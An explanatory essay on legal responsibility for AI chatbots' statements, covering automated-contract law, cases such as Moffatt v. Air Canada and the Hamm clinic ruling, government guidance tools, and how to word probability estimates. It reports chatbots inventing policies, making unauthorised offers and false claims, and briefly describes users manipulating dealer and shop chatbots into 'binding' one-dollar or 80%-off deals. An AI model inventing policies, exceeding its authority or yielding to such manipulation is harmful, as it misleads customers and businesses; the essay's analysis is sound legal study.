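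If the customer sued for the refund itself, she wouldn't have to prove that the shop was at fault or that the promise had harmed her, since a shop that has agreed to pay owes the money however carefully it built its assistant. She would have to prove fault and harm only if she claimed that false information had misled her. Even then, the shop would have a weaker defence than the company in the Hangzhou case, because it can check what its assistant tells people about one returns policy. The court excused that company partly on the ground that nobody could check answers across every field of knowledge.

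### Contracts that machines conclude

The Hangzhou ruling doesn't mean that a contract needs a human on each side. Vending machines have sold things for more than a century, and legislators removed most doubts about contracts made by computers long before language models existed.

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. A person can also form a contract with a program, for example by freely doing something she has reason to know will make the program complete the deal. A customer who clicks "Confirm return" clearly does this. It is less clear whether a customer chatting with an assistant does, because she may not know which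 of her replies, if any, completes the deal. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so it defeats the objection that no human approved the deal but doesn't prove that a deal was made.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that states can enact as their own. It covers AI systems whose output varies unpredictably as well as programs that follow fixed rules. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Three of its articles bear on an assistant's promises:

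- Under article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did.
- Under article 7, a system's action belongs to whoever the parties' agreed procedure designates. If they have agreed on none, it belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- Article 8, which is optional, stops a party from relying on an action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other side did not expect it.

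The guide lists circumstances that help identify the user under article 7, including who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited from the action. A shop that uses an assistant to arrange returns would easily count as the user. It is harder to treat the Hangzhou company as one, since it was not using its chatbot to make compensation agreements, so the case might have had the same outcome under the model law.

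Few countries, if any, apply these rules yet. UNCITRAL (2026) lists the model laws that states enacted in 2025, and the one containing these rules is not among them. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt that model law along with UNCITRAL's other recent ones.

When two programs trade, a court may have to decide whose knowledge counts. In Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off the price data used by a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm. The program fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software automatically bought ether at that price on behalf of other customers. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine replied that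 the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 must have known about.

A program that follows fixed rules has no knowledge of its own, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set the price to protect against missing data, not to profit from anyone's error, and the majority held that the trades stood. It also held that the other traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would work rather than about the terms of the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances, and he considered the mistake obvious.

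The majority's approach is hard to apply to a language model. No programmer chose the words "We will take the sofa back", and the people who trained the model had never heard of the shop. A court could look instead at what the shop knew when it wrote the assistant's instructions and when it monitored the results, or it could adopt Mance's test. The difficulty is smaller in an ordinary customer chat, because the customer is human and a court can ask what she knew.

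### The one-dollar car

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tried the ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealer in California. He told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Tahoe, which sells for more than $50,000, and said his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and added the phrase. The dealer took the chatbot down, Bakke did not get the car, and no court considered the matter.

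A court would probably not have rejected the deal for lack of an offer and acceptance. Bakke proposed a price, and the chatbot said they had a deal. The chatbot called its reply an offer, but it looks more like an acceptance, and judges can disregard a wrong label. Nobody had specified the trim or the delivery date, but American sales law allows such gaps if the parties meant to make a contract.

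The one-dollar price alone wouldn't settle whether the sale was binding either, since courts seldom ask whether a bargain was fair. In the United States a contract to sell goods for $500 or more normally needs a signed record, but that rule doesn't cover a sale at one dollar. The dealer also couldn't rely on the lack of human review, because California has adopted section 14.

Bakke's claim fails on outward intention. A reasonable person in his position would not have believed that the dealer meant to sell a new car for a dollar, and Bakke had even more reason to doubt it because he had dictated the reply himself. The words "legally binding" showed only that the chatbot had followed his instruction. His claim would also fail on apparent authority, because he, not the dealer, created the appearance of a commitment. He also could not say that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot.

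Even if a contract had existed, the dealer could have invoked the law of mistake. A party who knows that the other side has made a serious mistake about the terms generally can't enforce them. In a Singapore case, Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall, an online shop listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. Six friends ordered 1,606 of them, and the shop's system confirmed the orders automatically. In 2005 the Court of Appeal held the contracts void because the buyers had known the price was an error.

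California's courts may help a seller even when the buyer suspected nothing. In Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a customer tried to buy it at the advertised price. The state's Supreme Court found that the two had formed a contract, but let the dealer out of it because the error was made in good faith and enforcing the sale would have been unconscionable. A dealer whose AI assistant misquotes a price could make a similar argument, though a court might be less forgiving if the dealer knew the assistant often got prices wrong.

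### Offers and discounts in 2026

A dispute in Toronto in June 2026 was a much harder case than the one-dollar car. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto, the dealership he had bought it from. "Quinn", who he thought was an employee, texted him an offer of $27,162.79 Canadian, exactly what he still owed on his loan. According to Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, he replied with a slightly higher figure, and Quinn arranged a meeting, writing "let's lock it in today at 3:30". A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was invalid and the dealership would pay at most $20,000. After CBC News contacted the dealership, it honoured Quinn's original offer.

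Because the dealership gave in, no court ruled on whether there was a contract. In common law a counteroffer normally ends the original offer, which would help the dealership. But a lawyer CBC consulted thought Giacomelli could reasonably believe there was an agreement, since the chatbot had set up a meeting to complete it. A court would still have had to decide whether the agreed price was Quinn's or Giacomelli's.

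The dealership would also have struggled to show that the mistake was obvious. Its manager said that Quinn had mistaken the loan balance for the purchase price. The exact match between the offer and the loan balance might look suspicious in hindsight, but Giacomelli thought someone was finally listening to him. Hughes (2026) called it "quite a reasonable" offer in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), the dealership now lets only human employees make buy-back offers and will tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

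The owner of a small British online shop had a better case against a customer that February. He said on Reddit that the customer had spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to offer discounts on a theoretical order. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and eventually one for 80%. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded him, and the customer threatened to sue. According to dev.ua, the owner said the chatbot was only there to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m.

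The customer could argue that the shop accepted his terms by taking the deposit. But he had coaxed the chatbot into offering the price, and the rejected code was a clear warning that the shop had not approved it.

However, shops can't assume that every discount from a chatbot will look like an error. Fortune (2024) reported that Nibble, a start-up, had sold its haggling chatbot to more than 200 sellers of jewellery, furniture and car parts. Those sellers give it actual authority to lower prices within limits they set. A customer whom another shop's chatbot offers 10% off a sofa therefore has little reason to suspect that it has exceeded its authority. *It's okay to stub your toe* (Canadian Auto Dealer, 2026) recommends matching an assistant's authority to the risk, letting it book appointments freely but requiring human approval before it makes a binding offer to buy a car.

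### Marks that bind and marks that prevent binding

A mark meant to make a statement binding should include what a court would look for. It should name the shop as the party making the commitment, state exactly what the shop will do and by when, and explain how the customer can accept. The shop's order system could check each return against its rules and issue a number, so that the assistant only passes on a decision: "The shop will collect your sofa on Friday and refund 600 euros. Return number 4471." Because an assistant can invent a return number, the customer should be able to look it up in her account.

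A label can keep a statement from binding only if it changes what a reasonable customer understands before she acts on the statement. "This is an estimate. We agree to a return only when we issue a return number" does this, because she can see that she still needs a return number. Small print calling every answer non-binding is less effective if the assistant also writes "Your return is confirmed", because the two messages conflict and a court may give more weight to the specific one. Consumer law can also override unfair terms, and no label removes a customer's existing legal right to return goods.

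Wording a statement as a promise is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it binding. The Hangzhou chatbot promised to pay and committed nobody, while Quinn may have committed a dealership by arranging an appointment. In American sales law, a seller's factual claim about goods can become an express warranty even without a word like "guarantee", and Revision Legal, a law firm, warns businesses that this can apply to what their chatbots say. An assistant that tells a customer the sofa has a solid oak frame may therefore bind the shop.

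## Official policy from company and government assistants

Much of what a shop's AI assistant tells customers is the shop's rules. The assistant reports a policy when it passes on a rule from the shop's text that the shop has adopted, and invents one when it writes something that looks like a rule but that nobody at the shop adopted.

When an assistant says "Our returns policy allows 45 days", the customer can't tell from the wording whether it is reporting the policy or making it up. Checking the number doesn't settle this, because an assistant that never consulted the policy may guess correctly, and one that did may leave out an exception. Asking for the reason behind the rule helps little, since a model can make up a plausible reason as easily as a rule. The difference is where the statement came from, which the customer can see only if the assistant shows her its source and she opens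 it.

In April 2025 some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that each subscription covered only one device for security reasons. Other users took this for a new policy, and several said on Reddit that they were cancelling. Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI, which the email did not mention. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised and explained that a change to login security had unintentionally caused the logouts. The company also began labelling the AI's replies to support emails.

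The invented policy was convincing because it explained something that was really happening. Customers who switched computers to test it would have thought it was confirmed. The new label shows customers who wrote an email, but not whether the policy in it exists. Requiring a link to the policy would have been more useful, because Sam would have had no page to link to.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

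In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal describes a chatbot answer that contradicted the page it linked to. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that people who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims made after the trip.

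Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal.

The tribunal treated the claim as one for *negligent misrepresentation*, which meant that Moffatt had to prove five things:

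- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

The airline owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and it had already admitted that its assistant's words were misleading. The main remaining questions were whether the airline had taken reasonable care and whether the customer had reasonably relied on those words. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, settled both in three short paragraphs.

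Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why (paragraph 27). Rivers thought the argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". That theory is his interpretation of the airline's argument, although people often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

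The airline's better argument was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should check one part of its website against another (paragraph 28). He found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other was not, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable (paragraph 29).

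Air Canada could have tried to explain why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot. Staff normally write and approve a policy page, and every visitor sees the same text, whereas a chatbot may put together a new answer each time. (The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its own chatbot worked.) This is a good reason to trust the page more, but nothing on Moffatt's screen indicated the difference, and both the page and the chatbot carried the airline's name. If a company wants its policy page to prevail, it has to tell customers so beside the chatbot's answer, before they spend money.

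People usually assume that a page linked in a claim supports it, so a customer who believes the claim has little reason to check the page. If a furniture shop's assistant states a limit of 45 days and links to a page that gives 30, the link makes the wrong answer look better supported. It would be safer to have software copy the exact rule from the shop's records into the chat.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers, but it did not give the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers therefore held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. The decision leaves open whether well-drafted terms would have protected it.

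Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. An employee had told Moffatt by telephone that this fare was about $380 each way, and Air Canada offered no other figure. (Rivers made two addition errors of $10 each; his figures add up to $670.88.) Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Moffatt received roughly what the chatbot's rule would have provided, but the rule did not become Air Canada's policy, so a passenger who had read only the web page could not have claimed anything.

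The decision has had far more attention than its legal weight would suggest. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Much of the result depends on what Air Canada failed to explain or produce, so a better-prepared company could mount a stronger defence.

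### The clinic in Hamm

In 2026 a German court held a company responsible for its chatbot's answers, though no customer claimed to have lost anything. The company, Aesthetify, offers beauty treatments such as Botox, and its website had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether Aesthetify's two managing directors, who are both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. Asked again, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". Neither director had completed specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist in Germany.

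When a consumer association complained, the clinic switched the chatbot off. The clinic later restored it with an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The clinic admitted that the answers were false but refused to sign a promise to pay a penalty if they recurred, so the association sued.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the clinic from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable breach. The court had to decide whether the answers counted as the clinic's own conduct under the law on unfair competition. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, with no human deciding on any of its answers, and that it had been trained only on the clinic's own texts, which contained nothing false about the directors. The court replied that the clinic had chosen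 to run the chatbot and could steer it, as the easy repair had shown. It saw the chatbot as a technical means for the clinic to communicate with patients.

The Hamm court drew on a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice attributed the output of a contract-writing program to the company behind it. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because the earlier program assembled passages people had written in advance. But they thought the cases were similar enough because both companies had deliberately deployed a system that answered users without human involvement.

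Using the repair as evidence of control seems a little harsh on the clinic, since an error is much easier to block once someone has pointed it out. But the court's alternative ground meets this objection. Even if the clinic were liable only for failing to take care, it should have expected this question, because people considering cosmetic procedures care about a doctor's qualifications and the clinic had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed. The court left open what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

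The clinic's last argument was that the answers could not have influenced anyone, because consumers know that AI chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The court found no basis for this. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more, because they see machines as less prone to error, and added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. The judges cited no research for this view, so it is also an assumption, but a clinic that invites patients to ask its chatbot questions is in a weak position to object. Warnings about errors did help the developer in Walters v. OpenAI, a 2025 American defamation case.

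On the Hamm court's main reasoning, the association, unlike Moffatt, didn't have to prove negligence. It also didn't need a patient who had relied on the answers. By the same reasoning, a German furniture shop whose assistant misstated the returns policy could face an injunction before any customer had acted on the mistake. The law firm Härting advises companies to act quickly once they receive such a complaint, because they can't foresee everything a chatbot will say. Acting quickly wasn't enough for Aesthetify, because the court presumed that the violation could recur until the clinic signed the penalty promise.

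The judgment may still be overturned. It was not yet final in June 2026, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Hamm court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the attribution of a chatbot's false answers raised new legal questions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the ruling as one of two early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static web pages. Moffatt fits that view too, but in both cases the chatbot was speaking about the business that ran it. The Hangzhou company, whose chatbot answered questions on any subject, was not liable.

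### Law, binding rules and guidance

A government's assistant has to report several kinds of official text that differ in legal force. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. An agency can make binding rules, often called regulations, if a statute gives it the power. In the United States, the agency usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments first. Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or intends to apply it. Zinberg (2024), in *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, a paper for a think tank critical of regulation, notes that guidance documents greatly outnumber statutes and binding rules. Guidance documents do not have to go through the drafting procedure because they technically have no legal force.

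Some agencies mark their guidance as nonbinding. The US Food and Drug Administration prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of its guidance and explains that "should" introduces a recommendation rather than a requirement. An assistant that paraphrases such a document can omit the label and lose the meaning of "should". If it changes "should" to "have to", the user will wrongly think the law requires what the agency only recommends.

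When guidance is non-binding, readers are free to depart from it as long as they obey the law itself, but the agency may be free to depart from it too, even after someone has acted on it. People with lawyers can make use of their freedom to depart from guidance. Most people have no lawyer to tell them what the underlying law is, and *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) argues that an agency's explanation is therefore binding on them in practice.

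Blank and Osofsky studied the automated tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law, and interviewed officials responsible for them. They describe two main designs. Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, identifies the topic of a question and shows the user the agency's information on it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS)'s Interactive Tax Assistant asks a fixed series of questions and gives an answer based on the user's replies. Neither design lets the tool write its own explanation of the law, so these tools can't invent a policy as Cursor's assistant did, though they can still misreport one.

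The usual cause is what Blank and Osofsky call *simplexity*, presenting complicated law as simple without changing the law itself. For example, the tax assistant told users that the cost of artificial teeth was deductible, leaving out conditions that Blank and Osofsky find in the statute. Officials felt pressure to keep answers short because, as one put it, "people don't read". They also trusted the answers because staff had approved every one in advance. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", and that the tool could at most pick the wrong topic. But an explanation can misstate the law even when the agency has officially adopted it and the tool repeats it word for word.

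### What taxpayers may rely on

All the officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed agreed that users could not legally rely on the tools. Some also thought users did not rely on them in practice, because a person takes a legal position only later, by filling in a form. But one official who took this view said the agency had no general disclaimer telling users that the answers were not binding.

*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) retells an example from Blank and Osofsky's later book. A graduate who has just started a job asks the Interactive Tax Assistant whether she could deduct the cost of a business degree. One of the tool's questions is whether the expense relates to a "trade or business or employment already established", and she answers yes because she is already working. The tool's answer appears to allow the deduction. The rule that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses,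 which means she cannot take the deduction, appears only further down.

If she takes the degree because of this answer, she still can't claim the deduction. If she claims it anyway and the IRS checks her return, she owes the tax with interest and perhaps a penalty. Relying on the answer might help her only with the penalty. One defence, "reasonable basis", requires formal sources such as statutes, regulations and court decisions, and the tool isn't among them. Another requires her to have acted with reasonable cause and in good faith. Cauble thinks reliance on informal guidance can count as one factor in that defence, but it isn't decisive, and the Tax Court rejected the defence of a lawyer who claimed to have followed the instructions on a tax form. The IRS's manual also allows the agency to grant relief, after weighing several factors, to people whom its staff misled orally.

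Wrong answers can also make people pay too much tax. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a student with a swimming scholarship tells the tool that all of the money is payment for services, because she has to stay fit to compete and may have to attend fundraising events. The tool tells her that the scholarship is taxable, which may be wrong. If she discovers this after the deadline for correcting her return, she gets no extra time for having relied on the tool.

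Taxpayers who want an answer they can rely on from the IRS can request a *letter ruling* by setting out all the facts, discussing the relevant law and paying a fee. If the IRS issues the ruling, the taxpayer can generally hold the agency to it, provided that the facts were complete and the transaction went ahead as described. Because the IRS also gives answers that people can't rely on in this way, the public has to know which kind they have received.

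Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts’ Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, surveyed 2,191 American adults. Each participant read about a taxpayer who had consulted an IRS publication, the Interactive Tax Assistant or the telephone helpline, then explained what the guidance meant. The survey used four situations and three sources of guidance, for a total of twelve groups. Depending on the group, between 29% and 95% of participants read the guidance in a way that conflicted, or might conflict, with tax law. Of those participants, between 53% and 75% were very or extremely confident in their reading.

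Cauble also asked whether following the guidance would protect the taxpayer. In two situations where the guidance could make the tax treatment seem more generous than it was, 41% and 48% of participants expected no penalties. They were judging an invented taxpayer's problem with no money at stake, so they may have read less carefully than they would for their own return. But the people who misread the guidance were confident, which suggests that many would not have thought to check. In another survey, Cauble asked 143 tax preparers what they would consult on a client's question, and 85 named informal guidance or the IRS website.

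### The 2022 recommendation

Blank and Osofsky did their study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure. They proposed that when an agency's tool gives every user the same statement, users should be able to hold the agency to it unless it conflicts with formal law. They call such statements *unilateral* guidance. They would not extend the rule to *bilateral* guidance, which depends on the information users enter, because that information can be wrong or even dishonest. But they would let people who reasonably relied on either kind use that reliance as a defence against penalties.

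Cauble doubts that the Interactive Tax Assistant is bilateral. Users choose from fixed replies to fixed questions, so the IRS can work out every possible path and answer beforehand. She argues that people are, if anything, more justified in relying on an answer that seems tailored to their circumstances. Her argument seems right for a decision tree but, as she points out, it fails for generative AI because the agency can't predict the answers. According to her account of Blank and Osofsky's book, agencies had avoided using generative AI for guidance because they feared it would depart from the law.

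The conference itself was more cautious. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) asks agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence against penalties, and to announce their position prominently, but it does not recommend that any answer should bind an agency. It says an agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's explanations should tell users so, including in the written record of the conversation, and that users should be able to obtain that record with the date and time on it. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) includes a text on guidance written for individuals, which also covers how far people can rely on such guidance.

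Putting the notice in the record is sensible because a taxpayer will keep the record and show it to an adviser. But a notice that the agency may change its mind gives her no indication of how likely the answer is to be right, or where she could get one that the agency would honour. The notice would be more useful if it included where to get such an answer.

### Chatbots with a government's name on them

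In October 2023 New York City launched a generative AI chatbot on its MyCity website to explain its rules to business owners, using Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. The chatbot had wrongly said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords did not have to accept tenants who paid with rental assistance.

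The site carried a warning that the chatbot might produce incorrect or harmful content. When a reporter asked whether people could use it for professional business advice, the chatbot said they could, which contradicted the warning. The city strengthened its warnings and kept the chatbot running. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down to save money.

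A landlord who followed the chatbot's advice would have had a harder case to make than Moffatt. Moffatt wanted money from the company that had given him the wrong answer, while the landlord would be asking to be excused from a law that protects tenants, who had no say in what the chatbot told him. The city could compensate him or waive a fine, but making the chatbot's answer binding would take away the tenants' rights.

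Britain's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using the text of the government's main website, before offering it widely. In the first trial, which the service described in January 2024, nearly 70% of the users who answered a survey found its replies useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. But its answers were not accurate enough for a government site, and in a few cases it made things up.

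The trial also found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The service did not publish how many, so the finding shows only that this happens. The government went on to test a revised version in November 2024 with up to 15,000 business users. Trust in the name is a problem for any plan that relies on warnings, because a government's name signals authority and appears on the same screen as the warning. An organisation could reduce this effect by giving an experimental assistant a separate name and look, but that would also make it harder for people to tell a genuine government service from an imitation.

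### A letter that was not a decision

Sometimes an automated message seems to do more than explain a rule. The Australian case Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018) concerned a man who owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to him, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest, by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

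An officer had entered details into a computer system that produced the letter from a template. He testified that he had not decided to waive the interest. Two of the three Federal Court appeal judges accepted this, and held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter looked like the outward act, but the officer had not reached a conclusion, so there was no decision that Pintarich could hold the tax office to. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to technology, as government was increasingly making decisions without a person considering each one. The High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to hear an appeal.

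The majority in Pintarich asked what had gone on in the officer's head, which the recipient had no way of finding out. This is almost the reverse of contract law's test, which looks at what a reasonable recipient would understand. The Pintarich test would be even harsher if applied to a language model, because an assistant's "Your application is approved" could never be a decision, however official it looked, unless an official had reached that conclusion or a statute provided otherwise. Some Australian statutes do, by treating an approved computer program's decision as the responsible official's.

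A shop that issues return numbers spares people this uncertainty. An agency could do the same by sending an approval only when its records contain a decision that the recipient can look up.

### Whether agencies should be able to disown an answer

Agencies have a better reason than shops for refusing to honour a wrong answer, because they would be setting aside a law they had no power to change, not just spending their own money. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), a former navy welder on a disability pension had asked a personnel office how much he could earn from other work. The office gave him an out-of-date rule, he earned too much, and he lost six months of his pension. The US Supreme Court refused to restore it, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised. Otherwise officials could spend public money by giving wrong advice,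 whether by mistake or on purpose. The court also feared that agencies would give people less information if they were liable for what their staff said.

Generative AI makes this argument stronger. If its answers were binding, two people in the same position could owe different amounts of tax because the model had worded their answers differently. Someone could also rephrase a question until the assistant gave a favourable answer and then save the record. And if agencies responded by withdrawing their assistants, the people who can't pay for advice would lose the most.

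But this is mainly an argument for applying the law as written, and an agency can do that without punishing people for believing its explanation. The graduate with the business degree would still owe the tax, but not a penalty. The student with the scholarship could get extra time to correct her return, which would only give her what the law already allowed. Neither remedy would let a chatbot change the law, although a legislature might have to approve the extra time. Blank and Osofsky would require reliance to be reasonable, to deal with people who fish for a favourable answer, and the saved record would show what the person had asked.

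The fear that agencies will explain less is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how much they would withdraw. Blank and Osofsky expect officials to be more careful about what their tools tell people if agencies are bound by it. That is plausible for fixed text, which staff can check before publishing. With generative AI, an agency could accept responsibility for the passages that its software copies from approved guidance and mark the rest as explanation. For a question that the approved text doesn't cover, the assistant could pass the facts to an official who can give a binding answer, much as the IRS does with letter rulings. That would be slow and expensive, so agencies would probably have to reserve it for cases where a mistake would seriously harm someone.

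## Best guesses and how to word them

The furniture shop's returns policy doesn't mention packaging, so the assistant has no rule to report when the customer asks whether she needs the original box. It can still give her a best guess, which is the most likely answer based on incomplete evidence: "The warehouse will probably accept it without the packaging."

A best guess is a weaker claim than even a weak assertion. An AI that says "I think the limit is 45 days" presents 45 days as true, though with less commitment than in a flat statement. A best guess means only that one answer is more likely than any other. Suppose a shop collects sofas from Monday to Friday, and the van has a 40% chance of coming on Thursday and a 15% chance on each other day. "My best guess is Thursday" is then a good answer, even though there is a 60% chance that the van will come on another day. "It will probably be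 Thursday" would mislead the customer, because people usually take "probably" to mean more than an even chance, and she might take the day off work for nothing.

A refusal, such as "I don't know which day", is honest but leaves out that Thursday is more than twice as likely as any other day. Refusing makes sense when the evidence favours no answer, or when acting on a wrong guess could do serious harm.

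How to word a guess also depends on whether anyone knows the answer. Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), describes an intelligence officer who points to an airfield on a map and says that it is "almost certainly" military, which somebody on the ground could confirm. He adds that the country will probably extend the runways, which perhaps nobody knows yet, because its government may not have decided. If the warehouse has a rule about packaging, the assistant should include a way to ask the warehouse along with its guess, but if each driver decides at the door, nobody can tell her in advance.

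### What people hear in probability words

Sherman Kent helped to run the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates. In March 1951 one of these estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

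Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings in a table. They started with 11 phrases but settled on five because their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They used "possible" only for events they couldn't put odds on, and banned phrases like "serious possibility". Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that the table gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analysts wrote. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

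Two large institutions now have official tables. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses the scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also called ICD 203.

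| Climate panel | Probability | US intelligence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

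The panel's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas the intelligence ranges meet end to end. The two tables also define the same words differently, so an event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. A model has learned from text by both groups and by many more people who never saw either table.

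Readers don't follow the tables closely. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on a panel report and estimated what probability the authors meant. Some saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the panel's ranges, compared with 41% when the sentences included numbers. Access to the table helped only a little, so a shop that explains its assistant's vocabulary on a help page may not make it much clearer to customers.

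The errors were mostly towards 50%. The panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%, but the median reading was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives a mean reading of 62% for "very likely" from Budescu's research, far below the median of 86% that the 2009 volunteers gave without numbers. The figures may come from different groups, and a few very low readings pull down a mean much more than a median.

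Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, recommends always printing a numerical range beside each probability term and changing the panel's ranges to match how people ordinarily use the terms. When he and his colleagues used American answers to set new ranges and tested them on Australian and British readers, the share of readers' interpretations that fell within the ranges rose from 26% to about 40%, so most still fell outside. Some of that gain is automatic because the new ranges for the extreme terms are wider.

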